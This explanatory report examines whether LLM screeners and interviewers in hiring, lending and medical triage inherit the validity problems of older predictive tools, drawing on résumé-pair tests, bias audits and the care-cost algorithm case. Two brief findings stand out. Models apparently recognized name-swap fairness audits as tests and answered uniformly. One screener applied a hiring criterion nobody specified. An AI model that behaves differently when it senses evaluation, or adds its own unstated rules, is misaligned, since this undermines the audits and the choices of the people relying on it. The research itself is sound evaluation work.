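# Do LLM agents that make decisions about people inherit the validity problems of older predictive tools?

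## Predictive tools, their validity problems, and where language models enter

Employers, hospitals, lenders and public agencies have long used statistical tools to score people, particularly for screening and triage. In screening, an institution decides which applicants go forward. In triage, it decides whom to see or help first, and how urgently. A scoring tool turns facts about a person, such as test answers, past arrests or medical bills, into a number. That number stands for something the institution cares about but cannot observe directly, such as ability or medical need. Researchers call this hidden quality the construct.

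Researchers have also shown that predictive tools often have problems of validity, which is whether a tool does what its makers say it does. Some measure a different quality from the one intended, some lose accuracy in a new town or hospital, and some can be manipulated.

Since about 2023, large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have taken over parts of this work. An LLM agent is a system built on such a model that carries out several steps of a task. It can read a file, question the person, give a score and pass the case on. Whether it inherits the older tools' validity problems depends on how those tools arrive at a score and which of their steps the language model replaces.

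### From past records to a decision

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) pieces together how the hiring assessments sold by the company HireVue work. Suppose an airline wants to use one to hire flight attendants.

The airline first needs past records, so it asks about 400 of its current flight attendants to take the assessment, which may consist of games or video answers to set questions. It then picks a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will predict in place of the construct (here, job performance). For flight attendants, this is usually one-year retention, meaning whether the person was still in the job after a year. For salespeople it might be sales, and for tutors the average client rating. Software then fits a model by searching for the combination of assessment results that best separates the attendants who stayed from those who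 left. When a new applicant takes the same assessment, the model turns the results into a score. The airline invites everyone who scores above a threshold, say the top third, to the next round.

The usual measure for such a score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who had the outcome above a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Published AUCs for HireVue's models range from 0.68 to 0.81. At 0.68, the model ranks the wrong person higher in about 32 of every 100 such pairs.

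No one at the airline had to write down what makes a good flight attendant. Wang and colleagues build their definition of predictive optimization around this feature. An institution practices predictive optimization when it uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and makes decisions about those individuals based on the prediction. They use college admissions to show what does and doesn't qualify. A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits students based on the prediction is practicing predictive optimization. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score is not, because it automates a rule, and neither is one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because it automates a judgment.

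Predictive tools are attractive because human judgment is costly and inconsistent, and written rules are crude. A model fitted to outcomes applies the same standard to everyone, and that standard appears to come from the facts.

### Seven critiques of eight tools

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 news reports, papers, web pages and data-science contests and found 47 candidate examples of predictive optimization. They selected eight based on how serious the decisions were and how widely the tools were used, keeping only tools that were still in use and had enough documentation to examine. The eight are COMPAS (risk of reoffending or missing court before trial), the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child maltreatment), HireVue (job performance), EAB Navigate (dropping out of college), Upstart (creditworthiness), Facebook's suicide prediction, Optum's ImpactPro (medical risk) and Velogica (life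 insurance).

They also read more than 100 papers on the failings of such tools, as they recount in a short summary, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, and settled on seven critiques:

1. Intervention versus prediction: a correct forecast does not tell the institution which action would help, and the action may itself change the outcome.
2. Target-construct mismatch: the quantity the model predicts differs from the quality the decision is meant to depend on.
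3. Distribution shift: the people a tool meets in use differ from the people in its training records.
4. Limits to prediction: nobody can forecast individual lives very accurately, with or without machine learning.
5. Disparate performance: when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score whose stated risks are right for both groups will wrongly flag their members at different rates, and no adjustment to the algorithm removes the inequality underneath.
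6. Lack of contestability: people can challenge a decision only if someone explains it and hears appeals, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.
7. Goodhart's law: once people know that a measure decides their fate, they change what it sees without changing the quality behind it.

Wang and colleagues base their main claim, that all seven critiques apply to all eight tools, on evidence for each of the 56 pairings. In the 2023 draft, 22 pairings have concrete evidence about the tool in question. The other 34 have only partial evidence, which means research on a closely related tool or the researchers' own analysis. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which academics have studied heavily, account for 12 of the 22, while Velogica accounts for none. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps to secretive companies and a shortage of outside research. That explanation is fair, but a lack of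 research on a tool doesn't show that the tool failed. The 56 pairings are stronger evidence that developers had not answered the objections than that every tool had failed on every count.

Wang and colleagues use a different argument to extend their criticism from eight tools to the whole category. They argue that the flaws come from the modeling steps themselves (choosing a target, gathering records, fitting, deploying), which every such tool goes through. In the draft, they therefore called predictive optimization presumptively illegitimate. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they instead say that it fails on its own terms, by not delivering the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. In both versions, they put the burden of evidence on developers.

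An argument of this form applies to a language model only to the extent that the model follows the same steps, which it does in only some uses.

### What "valid" means

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) offers a vocabulary from the social sciences, especially psychology, for sorting the seven critiques.

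Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how closely a score relates to a later outcome. A score can have one without much of the other. If the airline's score tracks who stays for a year, it has predictive validity for retention, but it may have very little construct validity as a measure of performance if the best attendants tend to leave for better jobs. Predictive validity can also serve as evidence for construct validity. The Allegheny tool's score predicts whether a child will go into foster care. The tool's developers showed that children with higher scores were also at higher risk of a later hospital visit for an injury, and argued that foster placement is therefore a reasonable stand-in for harm.

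External validity concerns whether results from one setting hold in another. Reliability is how consistent a measure is when repeated, perhaps by a different rater or on a different day. A score must be reasonably reliable to be valid, but a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Reliability matters more than usual for LLMs because their output can change with the wording of the request.

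Coston and colleagues group threats to validity by whether the misalignment is in the inputs, the target, or the population. An input problem arises, for example, when a developer claims to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A target problem arises when a model predicts re-arrest and a court reads the result as reoffending. A population problem arises when a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approved, just as the airline sees retention only for the people it hired.

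Most of the seven critiques can be described as problems of validity or reliability. Target-construct mismatch is a failure of construct validity. Limits to prediction cap predictive validity, and distribution shift threatens external validity. Coston and colleagues classify strategic behavior as a reliability problem, since a score that worked last year may stop working once applicants adapt to it. They treat part of the intervention problem as a flaw in the target, because past records show what happened under past decisions. Disparate performance and contestability belong more to fairness and accountability, but Coston and colleagues argue that validity comes first even there, because a fairness check on predictions of re-arrest reveals little about fairness with respect to crime.

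### The jobs a language model can take

There are few reliable figures on how many institutions use LLMs for these decisions, and the best come from hospitals. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before, but this was mostly the older kind of tool. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 31.5% of the 2,174 hospitals that answered a 2024 questionnaire used generative AI, which includes LLMs. That figure covers any use, so it does not show how many hospitals use a language model to sort patients.

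Figures on AI use in hiring deserve more suspicion. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing software, reports that 58% of the hiring managers and hiring staff it surveyed use AI to screen résumés. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes another of the company's 2026 surveys, which put the share using AI for screening or ranking at 35%. Neither figure separates LLMs from older ranking software. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, says that 51% of organizations use AI somewhere in recruitment. As a rough check, The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that, by the official European count, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025.

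We know more about what an LLM can do in the pipeline than about how often it does it. Zhao and Wei's *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reviews 40 works on AI in recruitment and orders the systems by how much of the process they automate. In the airline example, an LLM might extract facts from an application, such as languages spoken or years in service jobs. It might score the application against stated requirements or compare it with others. It might also interview applicants, recommend a shortlist, or act by writing to applicants or moving them to the next round. A hospital could give an LLM similar jobs, such as reading notes, grading urgency, questioning the patient and passing the case to a nurse.

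Each step introduces its own errors, and early errors limit every later step. If the extraction step drops an applicant's language certificate, even a perfect ranking cannot recover it. Zhao and Wei single out an easily missed mistake in which a system treats a missing fact as a negative one, such as recording that an applicant has no work permit because the applicant did not mention one.

They use the word "agent" more narrowly than most sellers do, to mean a system that keeps track of the case, uses tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. This excludes a fixed sequence of LLM modules that each pass their output to the next. They also separate what a system can do from what its owner permits, which may be to observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, or carry the action out. For example, a system may interview applicants by itself but leave the hiring decision to a person.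 Of their 40 works, 27 stop at recommending and only two involve systems that carry out actions. None of the 40 shows that a system can safely make the final decision alone. The works were hand-picked, so these counts don't show how common each arrangement is in practice.

Language models also enter less visibly, when an analyst asks one to write the code for an ordinary predictive model. The resulting tool looks like the older kind, but a language model has made some of the choices that determine its validity. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic such requests in child welfare, health care and employment, and checked for one error. Suppose an agency investigated some families in the past and gave them services, and those families then did well. A model trained on all the records will rate similar families as low-risk, and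 the agency will turn away the people its services help. The agency wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a family with recorded features X. Naive code estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever the agency did. If the records contain everything that influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, and enough comparable families went without services, a simple fix is to train only on the families that received none.

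Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six models in the first round did this for child welfare or health care. Five newer models, tested in September 2026, did it in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the newer models acknowledged the problem in the written explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99–100%. So the LLMs could write the right code, but had difficulty recognizing that the problem called for it. Human analysts may not catch the error either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the experimenters had randomly assigned the analysts' LLM agent to favor.

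### Three ways to get a score

When an LLM produces the score itself, a great deal depends on what takes the place of the target variable.

The airline might write down its criteria (calm under pressure, two languages, experience with customers) and ask an LLM to grade every application against them, using no data on past employees or outcomes. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, this falls somewhere between automating a rule and automating a judgment, because the airline wrote the rule but the LLM determines what counts as evidence of calm. Strictly, it is not predictive optimization. It has no target variable to choose badly, and it avoids the bias that comes from training only on people the airline already hired, although the LLM's own training text may carry biases. The construct is still as hard to measure as before. The airline still has to show that the grades track ability, and it now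 has no outcome data to check them against. Résumé tests such as those of Castleman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, address part of this problem. Gaming may well get easier, since an applicant can write directly to a criterion stated in plain words. Contesting a decision may get easier for the same reason, provided the airline publishes the criteria.

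The airline could instead ask the LLM for the probability that an applicant will still work there in a year. That question brings back the target variable, along with every doubt about retention as a measure of performance, but the airline no longer fits a model to past outcomes. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) describes this approach as appealing because non-experts can classify people by typing a request, with no training pipeline. However, building that pipeline forced somebody to collect outcome records, and without such records nobody can tell whether the probabilities are accurate.

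Tests suggest that LLMs' risk estimates need checking. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) found that LLMs of that time ranked people in roughly the right order but were poorly calibrated: their stated probabilities did not match how often the outcome occurred. Conventional models trained on the same tasks were almost perfectly calibrated. Asking chat-style models for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer improved their calibration but made their ranking slightly worse on four of five tasks. How much poor calibration matters depends on the decision. An airline that invites the top-ranked third of candidates needs only the order, whereas a hospital that acts whenever a patient's risk passes 10% needs accurate probabilities.

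Accuracy also varies from task to task in ways that are hard to foresee. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covered 316 tasks and found large differences even among tasks drawn from the same dataset. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), an LLM with no labeled examples predicted deaths among cancer patients about as well as text classifiers trained on 264 to 1,733 records for each cancer. But in *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026), plain prompting predicted epilepsy after a head injury much worse than classifiers trained on embeddings, the numerical summaries that an LLM makes of a text.

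The remaining option, fine-tuning, is closely related to those embedding classifiers. The airline continues an LLM's training on past applications with known outcomes. The result is still the older kind of predictive tool, but it can use interview notes and cover letters that conventional models don't use. Zhang and Coston cite work on housing placement in which fine-tuning on summaries of caseworkers' notes could improve both accuracy and measures of fairness. But the airline still chooses a target variable and trains on the people it hired, so the critiques of those steps apply as strongly as before.

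None of the three methods guarantees that a score will lead to a good decision. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that an institution should judge a scoring system by what happens to people after it acts on the scores. They apply this to any method of prediction, including generative AI, and to predictions of hidden qualities as well as future events, so it also covers grades against written criteria. Whichever method the airline uses, it still has to find out whether the people it hires using the ranking turn out better than those it would have hired without it.

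## What the score measures

Large US health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, which has become the best-known case of a tool that predicts the wrong thing.

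They had the algorithm's inputs, target variable and scores, plus the health records of the people it scored, a combination outside researchers rarely get. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, the algorithm used a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race) to predict what the patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether it would help.

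The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the score measured need poorly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

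The two results fit together because the health system spends an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the causes of this gap, an accurate forecast of cost had to understate Black patients' need.

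To estimate the effect on enrollment, they ran a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is best read as an upper bound, since the swap used patients' actual health that year, which no algorithm could know in advance. In a more realistic test, they trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. Among patients above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were Black when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Yet the models were about equally good at predicting most outcomes, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the difference.

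Doctors corrected little of this. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health, and this target cut the bias by 86% on one measure. The fix was possible because the original target was a database column that researchers could compare with other columns and the manufacturer could replace.

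### Written criteria in place of a target

An LLM that grades people against written criteria has no such column. A hospital could ask one to rate each patient's need for coordinated care from the medical notes, without using cost. Unequal care could still affect the ratings, because patients with fewer doctor visits have less in their notes.

The harder problem is that words like "need" and "qualified" are vague. The model interprets them using associations from its training text and whatever the job description mentions. The score therefore still has a target, but one that nobody chose or can look up.

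Researchers can estimate how much weight a model gives each attribute without examining its internals. For *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Malt invented 10,800 profiles of software developers that covered every combination of a set of attributes, such as skills, experience, daily rate and ratings. They paired each profile with 16 project briefs and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, how likely the client was to hire the person. Because the attributes varied independently, the average change in score when one attribute changed gave the model's weight for that attribute. A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

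Some of the heaviest penalties fell on developers with too little experience and on those with no previous activity on the platform. The briefs specified skills, at least five years' experience, a daily rate and working arrangements, but not a history on the platform. The model added that criterion. A client might well agree with it, but one who wanted to give newcomers a chance would not know the model was applying it. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that asking for the probability of hiring may bring in factors other than fit, such as whether the freelancer would accept the job. Asking for a "quality score" might produce different weights.

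The weights are specific to one outdated model and one type of job, and real résumés are messier than these profiles. But the method should carry over, and an employer could use it to find out what its own screener rewards. An employer can also leave less for the model to interpret by describing what each grade means. For example, a rubric in *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes the lowest level of autonomy as relying on others when problems come up.

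### Résumé pairs with a known answer

An employer can't tell from a screener's weights whether it picks the right people. To test that, researchers need applicants whose correct order they already know. Recruiters' past choices are a poor guide to that order because recruiters also make mistakes, so in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and colleagues construct the applicants themselves.

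The test used 186 job descriptions in 25 categories, mostly technology and sales jobs, from the hiring platform Greenhouse. LLMs split each description into required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones. For equal pairs, they reworded the base résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two copies different demographic signals, either a name or something explicit, such as an award from an association for Black professionals. The full test had 6,809 pairs.

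Two axioms define the right answer. Let R(a) be the set of candidate a's attributes that are relevant to the job.

- Strict preference: if R(a) contains everything in R(b) and something more, the screener should prefer a.
- Indifference: if R(a) and R(b) are the same, the screener should treat a and b as equal, whatever else differs between them.

The screener P sees two résumés and either picks one or abstains, written ⊥. If S is the set of unequal pairs, each with a stronger candidate c⁺ and a weaker one c⁻, and E is the set of equal pairs, then:

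Ordering accuracy = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺]

Abstention on equal pairs = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[P(a, b) = ⊥]

The term 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so both measures are the share of pairs that the screener gets right. Castleman and colleagues call ordering accuracy "criterion validity". Personnel psychologists use that term for the link between a score and actual outcomes, which this test does not measure.

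In one of their pairs, the posting asks for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". The two invented applicants, Zackery Koch and Matthew Friedman, have the same qualifications, except that Koch's résumé includes a computer science degree from Harvard and Friedman's lists no education. R(Koch) therefore contains all of R(Friedman) plus the degree, so strict preference requires the screener to pick Koch. Picking Koch scores 1, and picking Friedman or abstaining scores 0. Seven of the eight models with a recorded answer got this pair wrong, and the error listed is abstention. If the test instead compared Koch's résumé with a reworded copy under another name, abstaining would score 1 and picking either applicant would score 0.

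This pair also shows a weakness in the answer key. The posting accepts practical experience in place of a degree, so if Friedman's work history is as good as Koch's, he arguably meets the requirement and the models were right to abstain. The answer key has a similar problem in another common error. The stronger résumé differed in a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion" for new technology. Six of nine models gave that claim no credit, and many recruiters would do the same. Average ordering accuracy was 0.66 when the added qualification appeared only in the résumé's summary, compared with 0.83 when it appeared in the body. Some of the responses scored as errors were therefore probably reasonable.

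The table gives Castleman and colleagues' results for all nine models. Where there is a range, the lower figure is for résumés that Claude wrote and the higher for résumés that Gemini wrote. The last column covers only software-engineering jobs.

| Model | Ordering accuracy, one qualification apart | Ordering accuracy, three apart | Abstention on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
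| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73–0.84 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.96 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest accuracy, averaging 0.96 over all unequal pairs. Accuracy fell when the candidates were closely matched, which is likely to be common when many applicants compete for a good job.

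For the median model, 93% of errors on unequal pairs were abstentions. For Claude Sonnet 4, this works out to a wrong pick in about three of every 1,000 pairs. An abstention does little harm if a person then reads both résumés, but many real systems can't abstain because they have to return a ranking.

Neither abstention nor ordering accuracy means much alone. A screener that always abstained would have perfect abstention and an ordering accuracy of zero. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of equal pairs, but it also abstained on a large share of the unequal ones.

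Castleman and colleagues also found that average ordering accuracy was 0.06 lower for nurse practitioners than for software engineers, and 0.09 lower when they started from real software engineers' résumés posted on Reddit. In the Reddit test, Claude Sonnet 4 got 0.92 and GPT-5 got 0.87. Rewording the instructions by hand made little difference to the best models, but it cut Gemma's accuracy from 0.96 to 0.69.

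### The same facts in a different résumé

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether changing a resume's layout or having a chatbot polish its prose affects which applicant ranks higher when the underlying record stays the same.

The résumés describe 102 invented candidates, six for each of 17 occupations (two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified). Each candidate has an original résumé in bullet points and four variants. One variant adds redundant wording, one turns the bullets into paragraphs, one polishes the style, and one imitates the jumble that software can produce when it extracts text from a formatted file. An automatic check removed any version that added or lost a qualification, leaving 505 of the 510.

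The LLM scored each résumé separately against the requirements of the occupation, and a program then compared the scores, so the order of the candidates could not affect the result. Ordering accuracy was the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher. The flip rate was the share of comparisons whose result changed when both résumés went from the original form to one of the variants.

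The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, ordered 78.1% of pairs correctly and had a flip rate of 29.6%. Mistral 7B ordered 64.4% correctly and had a flip rate of 41.4%. Flip rates for the LLMs in the main comparison ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. Using the chat format that a model's developers intended raised accuracy considerably, from 62.2% to 78.1% for Llama 3.1, but flip rates stayed high.

Chen and Xiao compared the LLMs with BM25 and TF-IDF, two standard formulas that search engines use to match keywords. The formulas were reliable but not valid, with flip rates of only 4.0% and 5.2% but ordering accuracy of 48.8% and 47.6%. They were stable mainly because the variants kept most of the key phrases, so the formulas found the same words each time.

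The flip rates sound a bit worse than they are. A result can be a tie or a lead for either candidate, so a move from a tie to a one-point lead counts as a flip. In addition, a fifth of the original pairs match candidates of equal standing, for whom a small change in either direction may not matter. Still, a one-point difference can decide whether a real applicant gets a place.

A larger caveat is that Chen and Xiao tested only small, downloadable models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. In Castleman and colleagues' equal pairs, one résumé was a rewording of the other, and the best models treated the two as equal at least 95% of the time, which suggests that larger models cope better with rewording. But those models were choosing between two résumés side by side, which makes it easier to recognize matching content than when an employer has a model score thousands of applications one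 by one.

### Newer models and the form of the question

Developers have since released successors to the models in both studies. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) applied Castleman and colleagues' method to four models, some of them newer (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B). They built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields such as law, medicine and education, and asked the models to judge them in six ways: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four.

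Among the answer formats, scores from 0 to 100 changed most often when qualifications changed, and shortlist-or-reject decisions changed least often. For a backend software engineer role, MiniMax-M3 gave the base résumé an average score of 72.0. The score fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing and rose to 81.2 when the résumé had three extra ones. When asked for a decision instead, the model shortlisted all three versions every time. An employer who saw only the decisions could not tell that the model scores the three versions differently.

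The right cutoff for a score depends on the model. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the score that best separated the résumés it would shortlist from those it would reject. That score was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that switched between these models but kept a cutoff of 60 would change its hiring standard without meaning to.

With checklists, which cover one stated qualification at a time, the models reliably noticed added qualifications but were less reliable at noticing missing ones. When three required qualifications were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. This matters for an employer that uses an LLM to enforce minimum requirements.

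Side-by-side comparisons were flawed in a different way, because all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time. Castleman and colleagues had randomized the order, which keeps this preference from favoring either résumé overall but also hides it in the average.

The answer key is imperfect here too, as average agreement was 81% when Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to check the intended order of the résumés. None of the four models is a flagship from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Judging by the gap between larger and smaller models in the earlier test, the best current models probably order résumés even more accurately, but these studies don't show by how much.

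### Differences between groups

An applicant's name is irrelevant to the job, so a valid screener should ignore it. Researchers have tested whether employers do so for decades by sending them identical applications under different names, and they now test LLMs the same way.

The direction of the bias appears to have changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with human employers. All 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men, and most later models favored women. Gao and colleagues suspect that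 developers overcorrected when training bias out of the models and have since become more balanced. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, since they favored White applicants in 2023, favored Black applicants in 2024 and showed no detectable gap in 2026, but the study did not test the cause.

In tests on résumé pairs by Castleman and colleagues, models favored White applicants in some cases and disfavored them in others. On equal pairs with explicit demographic signals, models wrongly picked White men 14% of the time, compared with 22% to 25% for the other three groups. With names alone, the rates were 10% to 12% for all four groups. For nurse-practitioner jobs, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the Black applicant in 37% of equal pairs and the White applicant in 14%. For wind-turbine technicians, four of the nine models leaned slightly toward White applicants. Castleman and colleagues also report a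 preference for White applicants in software engineering, but their race figures for that job are identical to their gender figures for every model. This is probably a copying error in which "W" for women was read as "W" for White.

The strongest test of recent models found very little difference by race or gender. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fictional cases in hiring, lending and medical triage. It put 40 names chosen to signal race and gender on each case, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

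How far a finding of no difference can be trusted depends on how well the test detects differences. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The test measured large disparities accurately but could not reliably detect small ones. For rankings, it was precise enough in hiring, but not in lending or triage, to rule out a penalty as large as one published earlier.

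They also found that models often recognize the usual kind of audit. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The models did the same when only a hobby differed. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which made the comparison between groups much harder to spot. In those rankings, position in the list still mattered about as much as any demographic signal. These models slightly favored the candidate listed first, whereas those tested by Roy and colleagues favored the later one.

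Names convey little information, and audits usually examine only one kind of answer. A model can favor women in one output and men in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked them to estimate a salary. On average, the estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, although several models from the same period favored women when Gao and colleagues asked who should advance. The male versions also contained stereotypically male adjectives such as "decisive". When Keita and colleagues used the same adjectives in both versions, the male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

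All of these audits would have missed the bias in the care-management algorithm. It did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. The bias came from a target that reflected Black patients' need less well. A written criterion can introduce bias in the same way. If a job description asks for unbroken employment, an LLM may apply that rule identically to every name and still reject more people who took time off to care for children. Obermeyer and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by checking whether one group was sicker than another at the same score. The equivalent test for hiring is whether people with equal scores do equally well in the job.

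### From the right order to job performance

The constructed pairs can't settle that question. A screener that fails them can't tell when a listed qualification is missing, so it will pass over better applicants if those qualifications matter for the job. Passing them shows much less, for two reasons.

The axioms apply only when one candidate has everything the other has and more. Most real choices involve trade-offs, such as a degree against five more years of experience, and a model could weigh these badly and still get a perfect score on the test.

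The test also treats the job description as an accurate account of what the job requires. If a manager copied the requirements from an old advertisement, even a perfect screener will select people who match that advertisement, whether or not they suit the job. The job description is then a convenient proxy that nobody checked against the real goal, as cost was in the care-management algorithm.

A search of recent preprints found no study that links LLM résumé scores to later job performance. Companies may have unpublished results of this kind. Zhao and Wei make the general point in their review that better results on stored recruitment data are evidence about that task but do not prove better hiring or job performance.

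Such studies are also rare for older hiring tools. Castleman and colleagues cite an investigation of 18 vendors of older algorithmic hiring assessments, only one of which had published validation studies. An employer could provide some of the missing evidence by having an LLM score every applicant, hiring without looking at the scores, and comparing the scores with performance a year later. The comparison would leave out rejected applicants, but it would show whether higher scores go with better work among those hired.

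## Interviews conducted by AI

A résumé screener can judge only what applicants have written about themselves. If a résumé lists a programming language, the screener cannot find out whether the applicant knows how to use it. Many older tools had the same limit because they scored existing records, such as arrests or insurance claims. An LLM can question the applicant, and this is the best argument that language models ease the old validity problems. An employer that can ask people to show a skill can rely less on proxies such as degrees, and people with short or unusual records can supply evidence that their files lack.

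Some older assessments also gathered new evidence, as HireVue's did with games and video answers. But their questions were fixed in advance, so they couldn't follow up on a vague answer. A human interviewer can, but interviewers are expensive, and employers usually interview only a few finalists. An LLM makes it affordable to interview every applicant.

### From job description to report

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied AI Recruiter, an interviewing system that belongs to the hiring platform micro1. Two of the four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, are affiliated with micro1. One job in the study, which they revised in August 2026, was for a junior front-end engineer, who builds the parts of a website that users see. An interview for this job has six steps:

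1. The system reads the employer's job description and draws up a list of skills (here React, JavaScript and CSS, three tools for building web pages) and a plan for the interview.
2. It asks an opening question about each skill.
3. It writes follow-up questions during the conversation. If an applicant mentions building a booking page in React, for example, it might ask what made the page slow and how the applicant fixed it.
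4. It sets a short coding task. The whole interview takes 30 to 40 minutes.
5. An LLM reads the transcript and the code and rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior".
6. The recruiter receives a report with these ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, an automated proctoring score, and a link to the video and transcript.

The follow-up questions let the system probe an answer as a person would. They also make each applicant's test slightly different, so someone could get a lower rating because they happened to get harder questions. And because the skills list comes from the job description, the interview inherits any mistakes in it, just as résumé screening does.

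Recruiters rarely open the link to the video and transcript, so they are unlikely to notice a mistaken rating. Outsiders can't inspect the rating step because micro1 keeps its prompts secret.

### Call-center jobs in the Philippines

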